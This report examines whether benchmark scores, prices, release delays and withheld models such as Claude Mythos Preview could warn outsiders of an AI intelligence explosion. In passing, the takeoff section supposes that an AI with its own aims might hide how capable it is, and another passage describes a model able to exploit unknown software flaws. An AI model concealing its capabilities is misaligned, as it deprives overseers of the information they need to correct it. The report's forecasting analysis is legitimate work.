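# Market Signals as Early Warnings of an Intelligence Explosion

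## What an intelligence explosion would be, and what counts as evidence of one

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the research behind new AI systems that progress becomes far faster than its earlier trend. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. As Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would design even better machines. This process is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do that research better.

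Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure, *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote that "we are not there yet". The people building AI fear a violent acceleration soon, according to *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), while the futurist Ramez Naam makes the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

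In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train models at or near the best level available. They also warn that outsiders who try to infer the state of automation from indirect signals will do far worse than the developers' own monitoring would. Outsiders can still observe test scores, prices, profits and what customers buy. How useful these signals are depends on what an intelligence explosion would consist of and which parts of it would necessarily be visible from outside.

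### The feedback loop and its condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the process as a loop. It focuses on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. The economists use this concept instead of the more popular "recursive self-improvement", which has several meanings. Two of the nine explain in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that some people use the popular term for any feedback from models to better models, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for full autonomy.

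The loop starts with algorithms, the methods developers use to train models. A more efficient algorithm reaches a given level of ability with less computing power. On one measure, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model contributes more to research, which leads to further algorithmic improvements sooner. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, through effects that aren't specific to AI. They may speed up the search by serving as tools, or slow it down if the easy ideas have already been used.

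To measure the strength of each link the paper uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays put. If 1 percent more fertiliser gives half a percent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5. Along a chain of links, the elasticities multiply. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ for the capabilities of the models. Acceleration sustains itself when

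$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries. The product is the indirect effect through AI, which is the effect of better algorithms on capabilities multiplied by the effect of higher capabilities on the rate of discovery. If the sum is below one, each round of progress is proportionally smaller than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If it is exactly one, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If it is above one, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve.

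Some invented numbers show why the dividing line is a sum of one. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 percent gain in algorithms raises capabilities by 2 percent, and each percent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.25 percent. The sum is 0.3 + (2 × 0.25) = 0.8. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, discoveries then come about 1.74 times as fast. They would have to come twice as fast to sustain the same percentage growth, so the growth rate falls by about 13 percent. Now suppose the models become better researchers, and each percent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent. The sum is then 0.3 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that the direct effect alone is well below one. Whether the sum exceeds one therefore depends on the effect that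 runs through AI, which Cunningham and colleagues tentatively judge to be too weak at present but getting stronger.

The condition assumes that human labour and computing power stay fixed, but in practice both have been growing. The same paper cites estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. An outsider who sees progress speed up therefore cannot tell from the pace alone whether the loop has strengthened or developers have bought more chips.

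Elasticities can also change over time. If AI speeds up one component of training but not another, the slower component comes to dominate the cost and the gains stall. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential, for example, can at most double its efficiency. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that ends. In its early months, a growth spurt would presumably look just like the start of a larger acceleration.

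In the strict mathematical sense, an intelligence explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. To reach it, the time needed for one cycle of the improvement loop, which Ord calls the generation time, has to shrink rapidly towards zero. Price lists can't settle whether this will happen, but public data could bear on the looser sense of the term, which is progress far above the earlier trend.

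### Why full automation does not guarantee acceleration

Anthropic's 80 percent figure measures automation. Inferring an explosion from automation requires an extra premise, which Good left out and many people still do. If a developer replaced every researcher with an AI system that did the same work at the same cost, its research would be fully automated but would progress at the same pace as before. For progress to speed up, each new generation of systems must improve on the last by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the remaining ideas. Progress must also not be held back by a shortage of other things research needs, such as chips for running experiments and good data. Sarma and colleagues add that rising automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

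*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. If only efficiency improves, automated work becomes abundant, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. In the paper's model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of the other.

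An intelligence explosion doesn't require full automation of research either. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is possible even if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. The model leaves out limits on training and experiments, which is a large omission. The share of research that AI performs at a given time therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion. The more important evidence is how fast that share changes and how much research output grows.

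### Narrow and broad acceleration

The basic model uses a single quantity for everything an AI system can do, which Cunningham and colleagues then split into narrow and broad capabilities. Narrow capabilities help improve algorithms. Broad capabilities raise economic output and are what customers pay for. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on narrow capabilities, so a developer could meet it, with its algorithms improving faster every month, while its products improved at the usual rate.

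This could happen because a computer can check whether a new training method saves time. It can't quickly test whether a negotiation went well or a legal strategy was wise, and there may not be enough data on such tasks to learn from. The paper considers a narrow acceleration likelier in the near term. It also concedes that separating these kinds of work so cleanly is a strong simplification, since a system that excels at optimising algorithms would probably excel at other easily checked work, including mathematics and much of programming. Because programmers pay for AI models, even a narrow acceleration might affect one large market, provided the developer sold the improved model.

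Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months. Prices and customers' choices can respond only once a capability is on sale, and national statistics respond later still. Withholding, which means using a stronger model inside the company without selling general access to it, stops this sequence before deployment.

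The market also feeds back into research. Better models earn more revenue, which firms spend on chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly under way within individual firms. It makes market signals harder to interpret, because sales can boom and progress can speed up together without AI having done any of the research.

### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long held opposing views on how fast it would happen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares their arguments.

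Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defends slow takeoff. He argues that AI will speed up AI research a little, then considerably, before it transforms it, and that somebody will sell each version because each is useful. His test for slow takeoff is whether world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, outsiders should see AI revenue, investment and eventually economic growth climb to extraordinary levels well before the end of the takeoff. "Slow" is relative, though. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson, usually placed in the slow camp, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

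Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the subject since the early 2000s, expects outsiders to get hardly any warning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his expectation that growth stays at 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On this view, regulation may keep intermediate systems off the market, and a system with aims of its own may hide how capable it is. The decisive step may also have no weaker forerunner, just as nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb before the first one.

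Yudkowsky's best argument that smooth inputs need not produce smooth outcomes is an analogy with nuclear physics: a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 successors but runs away if each produces 1.001. The AI loop has a similar threshold, but a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a new generation of models takes months. If the value in the inequality above is 1.01, the growth rate rises by less than 1 percent with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. In this model, then, crossing the threshold would cause no jump that a competitor or customer could notice. This supports Christiano's case for continuity, but it also makes it less likely that a market signal would mark the date of the crossing.

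Gradual progress in AI also does not guarantee gradual change in the economic record. *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI part begins at 1 percent of output and doubles every year while the rest grows at 3 percent, total growth is about 4 percent in the first year and still under 10 percent in the fourth. It reaches 37 percent in the seventh, even though the AI part's growth rate has not changed.

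Present data can't easily distinguish the two views, because the fast view also predicts ordinary figures until takeoff begins. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. On another view, which Sarma and colleagues call persistent bottleneck, a decade or more could separate fully automated AI research from superintelligence, and a calm market would be correct.

### Likelihood ratio and lead time

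A signal that fits an intelligence explosion may also have many other explanations. The standard measure of how strongly it supports an explosion is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if one developer is accelerating divided by its probability if none is. A signal's lead time is the time between when outsiders can first see it and when the outcome occurs.

Suppose a regular at a café puts the odds that it will soon close at 1 to 9. One morning the café cuts its prices. If six in ten failing cafés cut their prices and three in ten healthy ones do, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 percent. Later a "To let" sign appears in the window. Nine in ten closing cafés put one up and only one in a hundred of the others do, so the likelihood ratio is 90, and the sign alone would have raised the original odds to 10 to 1. The sign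 is far better evidence, but it goes up only a week before the café closes, and the price cut came three months earlier. The absence of a signal is also evidence, so if prices had stayed the same, the probability of closure should have fallen from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

For AI, the top of the ratio, the probability of seeing a signal if an explosion is under way, depends on the kind of explosion. A signal that would be nearly certain in a broad acceleration, with the best model on sale, could be improbable in a narrow one conducted in secret. A forecaster has to average over such cases. The more weight the forecaster gives to the view that an explosion would be fast, the closer the ratio for most market signals comes to one, and a signal with a ratio of one should not change the forecast. The bottom of the ratio, the probability of seeing the signal without an explosion, depends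 on what else could cause it, and a young industry with fierce competition and falling costs has many other possible causes.

Six kinds of public signal could be evidence of an intelligence explosion. Benchmark scores, the results of models on standard tests, measure capability most directly, but outsiders see them mainly for models that a developer chooses to release. API prices are what developers charge outside programmers to use a model, usually per million tokens, which are small pieces of text. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, the largest part of which is inference, or running a trained model. Switching, the movement of customers' spending or usage from one developer to another, would reflect a lead in broad capabilities if buyers had access to the better model.

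Computing power is an input to the research side of the loop. A developer that finds its own AI systems unusually productive as researchers has a reason to give them chips that could have served customers, and that shift could be visible even if the acceleration is narrow. Asset prices, from technology shares to interest rates, reflect investors' expectations about all of this, so in principle they could move before any product is released, but they can reflect only what someone willing to trade already knows or suspects.

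## Benchmark parity: the argument of August 2025 and what followed

Benchmark parity means that rival developers' best public models score about the same on standard tests. It became an argument against the intelligence explosion in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote a post on X whose main point, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, was that fear of one dominant AI model now looked far-fetched.

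Sacks argued that the leading models clustered around similar scores, that their developers kept overtaking one another with each new version, and that the models were becoming more specialised. He presented this as evidence against what he called "Doomer narratives", which he said predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. The overtaking, he wrote, "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". Sacks did not deny that models were improving, and he cautioned that the "AI race is highly dynamic so this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post in *David Sacks is correct*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios for AI, whether destructive or utopian.

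### Not yet, or never

Sacks argued that no intelligence explosion had happened by August 2025 and that none was coming. The clustering of benchmark scores is good evidence for the first claim, because a model far ahead of its rivals would have topped nearly every test, provided its developer had released it. The second claim requires the further assumption that a process that hasn't begun by a certain date won't begin later. Sacks conceded in his own caveat that the scores can't justify this assumption.

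The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), attacked the claim about the future. He argued that the peace of 1911 did not refute someone who had warned in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers, and that knowing nobody with Covid in February 2020 was no reason to call it a false alarm. He criticized Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, among others, for calling imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI as flexible as a human expert) "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz argued that GPT-5 was on trend and looked like a small step because OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but only one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* likewise blamed the disappointment partly on OpenAI's choice of name.

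Zvi conceded that competition was closer than one would have expected, and he thought Krishnan's view reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. He was less fair when he attributed to Sacks the idea that models weren't improving.

An uneventful period is still evidence, despite the comparison with 1911. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance to one developer pulling away before August 2025, 50 percent to its happening later and 40 percent to its never happening. Parity in August 2025 rules out the first case and raises the other two to about 56 and 44 percent. A forecaster who had put 40 percent on an early breakaway would have to revise far more. GPT-5 therefore counted against forecasts of a breakaway by 2025 and had almost no bearing on others.

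### The scores since GPT-5

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier (the best score so far) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had advanced by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 14 points a year on 5 November 2026. At that rate, a one-point gain takes nearly four weeks.

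Sacks's description can be checked directly against Epoch's data. The table gives each developer's best public score when GPT-5 came out and a year later.

| Developer | August 2025 | August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 12 |
| Moonshot AI | 140.6 | 157.3 | 17 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 12 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9 |
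| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22 |

Anthropic went from fifth place to first, leading OpenAI by less than a point, well inside the margin of error. Sacks's description had held up for a year. The gap between first and fifth place, though, was about six points on both dates. Anthropic also gained 50% more than OpenAI over the year. Since it started further back, its faster gain is ordinary catching up and not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

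Leads on the ECI have been short. By Epoch AI's calculations, GPT-4 held the top spot for about a year from March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

However, these figures count models, and a developer often breaks its own record. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and August 2026. It held first place continuously from December 2025 to June 2026 with four successive models. In late April, its lead over the best rival reached nearly six points, or five months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic erased that lead less than seven weeks later with Claude Fable 5.

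Parity among the leaders continued into late 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, while Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 shared the top spot. Fable 5.1 had gained two points without any change to the model. Epoch AI fits all results jointly, so new data can change old scores, and this revision was as large as Astra's earlier lead over Fable 5.1. Epoch's trend line, extended to that week, reaches about 167, so the frontier was roughly on trend.

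Other indices show a similar pattern. In September, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index. On 17 November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it ranked Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's best model scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59.

None of this rules out an acceleration shared by the leading developers, and one has already occurred. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Several developers stayed close together throughout. Epoch's analysis included a model from November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the speedup.

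### How rivals close a gap

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In its account, each era begins when one developer completes some promising research, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead. Rivals then close the lead by working out what the developer did and reproducing it, sometimes by distillation, which means training a model on the leader's outputs.

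They measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the first closed model of each era. For each era, they averaged scores on tests from that period, scaled so that the best result on each test was 100. Meta's Llama 2 started 36 points behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and open models closed the gap in July 2024. In the reasoning era, the gap began at 12 points and closed in eight and a half months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

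Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the closing time halves with each era. This trend rests on only three eras, and the closing time measures how long followers take to match the first strong model of an era, by which time the leader has a better one. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, OpenAI's best public model was still 7.5 ECI points ahead.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged the current frontier by an average of four months and 8 points in the first months of 2026. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in spring 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are secret. The gap on private tests may be overstated, because testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

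Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, compares differently with its rivals depending on the measure. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at a lower price. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that Sacks called the result "concerning" and used it to argue that regulation could make America lose its lead over China. Eleven months earlier, he had welcomed the clustering of models from American companies. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, five points below Fable 5. A closed model had first passed 157.3 in March, so K3 was a little over four months behind.

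Followers also catch up by buying training environments that leaders bought earlier. Much current training uses reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where software can check whether the model succeeded. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a few American developers pay enormous sums for new environments, and the fast followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

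Copying limits how far an acceleration at one developer would widen its lead. Suppose its rivals always match its public model of four months earlier. If the developer's rate of improvement doubled from 14 points a year to 28, its lead would grow from about 5 points to about 9 and then hold steady, because the rivals would also be improving at 28 points a year. Outsiders would still see near-parity, but the frontier would be rising twice as fast. Rivals can copy only what they can observe or buy, so a developer that kept its best model to itself would slow the copying.

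### Why models can look more equal than they are

A test saturates when the best models approach the maximum score, after which it can no longer measure differences between them. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Fable 5 scored 88 percent in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 about 75, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A few months later GPT-6 Astra reached 98 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so no successor can beat it there by more than two points. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, observes that tests meant to stay difficult for years saturate within months.

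A composite scale such as the ECI reduces the problem by including tests of varied difficulty, though it still needs some that are hard enough for the best model. In one version of Epoch's data from mid-2026, Fable 5 scored 161, with an uncertainty range of 158 to 169. The range extends much further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect if few remaining tests could separate the strongest models.

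Human votes can also hide differences between models. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and a formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into ratings. In March 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, which means people would prefer the top model to the fourth only 53 percent of the time. OpenAI ranked fourth on Arena but led the ECI by more than three points that month. Most everyday questions don't need a frontier model, so voters have little chance to notice which one is stronger.

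Training towards tests also produces parity that may not extend to real work. Lambert argues that a follower can keep up on any benchmark for which it can build a matching training environment. He presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on such tests than the American ones do, although he considers their models strong. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their composite, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

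Averages hide differences between fields, which matter more for recursive self-improvement. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The two models were close overall because these differences offset each other. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. A narrow acceleration should appear in coding and research tests before it moves an overall average, so an outsider who follows only the average would miss its beginning.

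Similar benchmark scores also don't show how capable the models are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is better evidence against a completed takeoff than benchmark parity is, at least among models on sale.

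### What a release delay hides

Even with perfect tests, outsiders would get outdated information, because developers release models some time after building them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. A six-month delay is therefore realistic, if a little long for 2026.

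Two hypothetical developers have equally capable models, improve by 14 ECI points a year, and release each model six months after building it. One of them then doubles its pace to 28 points a year. The gap between their internal models immediately starts growing by 14 points a year. The gap between their public models stays at zero for six months, because both developers are still releasing models built before the acceleration. After that, the public gap equals the internal gap six months earlier.

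| Months since the acceleration began | Internal gap | Public gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 7 |
| 18 | 21 | 14 |
| 24 | 28 | 21 |

For the first six months, outsiders would see the same scores with or without the acceleration, so parity has a likelihood ratio of one. After a year they would see a lead of 7 points, but the real lead would already be 14 points, equal to a year of progress at the old pace.

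The example is mild because the faster developer doubles its pace only once. If its pace doubled again after six months, to 56 points a year, the internal gap at the end of the first year would be 28 points. The public gap would still be 7, so the public record would be the same for a single speed-up as for a self-sustaining acceleration.

Release schedules can also create meaningless gaps in scores. Between late February and mid-August 2026, Epoch's data contain no new full-size model from Google, only small, fast ones and an open-weight one, and Google fell five points behind Anthropic. Gemini 4 then came out, and Google's best score rose nine points in about ten weeks, a rate of more than 40 points a year. The jump more likely reflects the eight months Google had gone without releasing a large model than progress at that rate.

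### A gap large enough to matter

A seven-point lead after a year would not be convincing, because ordinary competition has produced one that large. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it led the best rival model by 7.5 ECI points, thanks to a new method. Five weeks later DeepSeek's R1 had cut the lead to three points, and by the end of March Google was ahead. Even a larger lead can be misleading if judged by size alone. GPT-4 was 11 points ahead of Google's best model in May 2023, when few companies were seriously competing.

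These leads were all largest near the start and shrank as rivals released new models. If a developer's research were accelerating, its lead would instead grow with each round of releases. A reasonable warning threshold is a lead of more than 10 ECI points, about nine months of progress at the current pace, that lasts at least six months and keeps widening while rivals release new models. The lead should also appear on private tests that are far from saturated. No lead since GPT-4's has come close to this threshold. A lead of under 4 points, or one that lasts less than three months, should hardly change a forecast.

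This standard would keep false alarms rare but greatly shorten the lead time. In the example, the public gap passes 10 points in the fifteenth month. By the time it has stayed above that level for six months, the acceleration has been under way for nearly 21 months and the internal gap is 24 points.

The pace of the public frontier would give an earlier warning. Epoch publishes a 90 percent prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model, and in late 2026 the top of that interval was about 6 points above the trend line. If the faster developer in the example started on the trend, its public models would exceed the interval about 11 months after the acceleration began, more than three months before the gap between developers reached 10 points. This would happen even if rivals copied every improvement and kept the scores close. But a break in the trend would not be enough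 to establish its cause. Reasoning models, which human researchers invented, raised the pace by a similar amount when they arrived in 2024.

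## Strong models kept inside the company: Claude Mythos Preview and the reports of November 2026

If a developer delays a model's release, the public record of its scores is late but eventually filled in. If the developer withholds its best model altogether, outsiders may never see the scores. The closest available test of what they would miss comes from periods when a developer had a stronger model than any it sold and outsiders later found out. This sample is biased because it excludes models that companies kept completely secret.

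In 2019, OpenAI at first declined to release GPT-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, describes that decision as a general precaution about a model that proved harmless. A closer precedent dates from August 2025, the month in which David Sacks argued from benchmark parity. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it already had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. Anyone who judged OpenAI by GPT-5 alone underestimated its ability in mathematics. However, OpenAI had publicised the competition result, so the stronger model was not a secret.

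### Fifteen weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for six weeks before the company announced it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gives its staff an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports a leaked draft, and Anthropic confirms the model | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and names its partners | 42 |
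| 9 June | Anthropic puts Fable 5, a comparable model, on general sale | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 after a US government order | 108 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to sale | 127 |

Anthropic's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, gives the February date. Before giving staff access, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, a step it had never taken before. Outsiders first learned of the model through an accidental leak. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, so anyone could search nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Nolan (2026) reported on one of them, a draft announcement of the model, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The draft already had a publication date, so the leak brought forward a disclosure that Anthropic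 had planned.

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave access for defensive security work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

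Anthropic said it restricted the model for security reasons. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them first. The system card says the restriction was not required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Cost was also a reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes the drafts, which call the model "very expensive for us to serve", and reports that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

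On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the earlier price. If a request concerns hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, filters pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed. Anthropic told them to expect it to match or slightly exceed Mythos Preview in most cases. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that, less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

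General sale lasted three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

An outsider who followed only public models that spring would have misjudged Anthropic's position. OpenAI led the ECI throughout, and its lead in late April suggested that Anthropic was at least five months behind. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for two months. When Fable 5 erased OpenAI's lead in June, the public record showed a sudden jump in ability, though most of that ability had existed since February. OpenAI may also have had stronger unreleased models, so outsiders could not have worked out the true ranking.

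But the 105 days between internal use and general sale were not an unusually long delay. OpenAI took about twice as long to release GPT-4 after training it, and did not describe that as withholding the model. An outsider who assumed an ordinary delay would have been roughly right about how old the public models were, but would not have known how much better the next model was.

### What the hidden model did for research

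Mythos Preview's system card contains unusually direct evidence about acceleration. Anthropic combined its internal test results into its own version of the ECI and plotted the scores of its record-setting models over time. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three recent models marked the break. The measurement is uncertain because it uses few models, and few of the tests were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Still, it indicates that Anthropic's progress sped up while its public models appeared to be falling behind.

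Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the speed-up. The people involved told the company in interviews that the gains came from specific advances by human researchers, made without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were secret. External reviewers saw more, but everyone else has to trust the developer on the most important point, whether AI or people caused the acceleration. The card's argument from timing requires less trust. The steeper slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution must have come from earlier, weaker models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research could appear only in its successors.

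Researchers were using Claude Mythos Preview in their work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI. The company believes the real figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found them overstated.

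When researchers produce four times as much, AI progress speeds up by less than a factor of four, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. The system card estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress responds to researchers' output with a constant elasticity, and a 40-fold rise in output doubles it, the elasticity is roughly 0.19, and a fourfold rise speeds up progress by about 30 percent. On the ECI that would mean 18 points a year instead of 14, or two extra points after six months. Even this overstates the change, because the fourfold figure is relative to researchers who had no AI, while the 14-point trend already includes help from earlier models. An effect of this size would fall within the margin of error even if the developer released every model on the day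 it was ready.

Outsiders could read the system card on 7 April, nine weeks before they could buy a comparable model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, recommends tracking the gap between the models a company uses for its own research and those it sells. The report argues that a company will keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive position. It also notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to reveal.

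### The reports of November 2026

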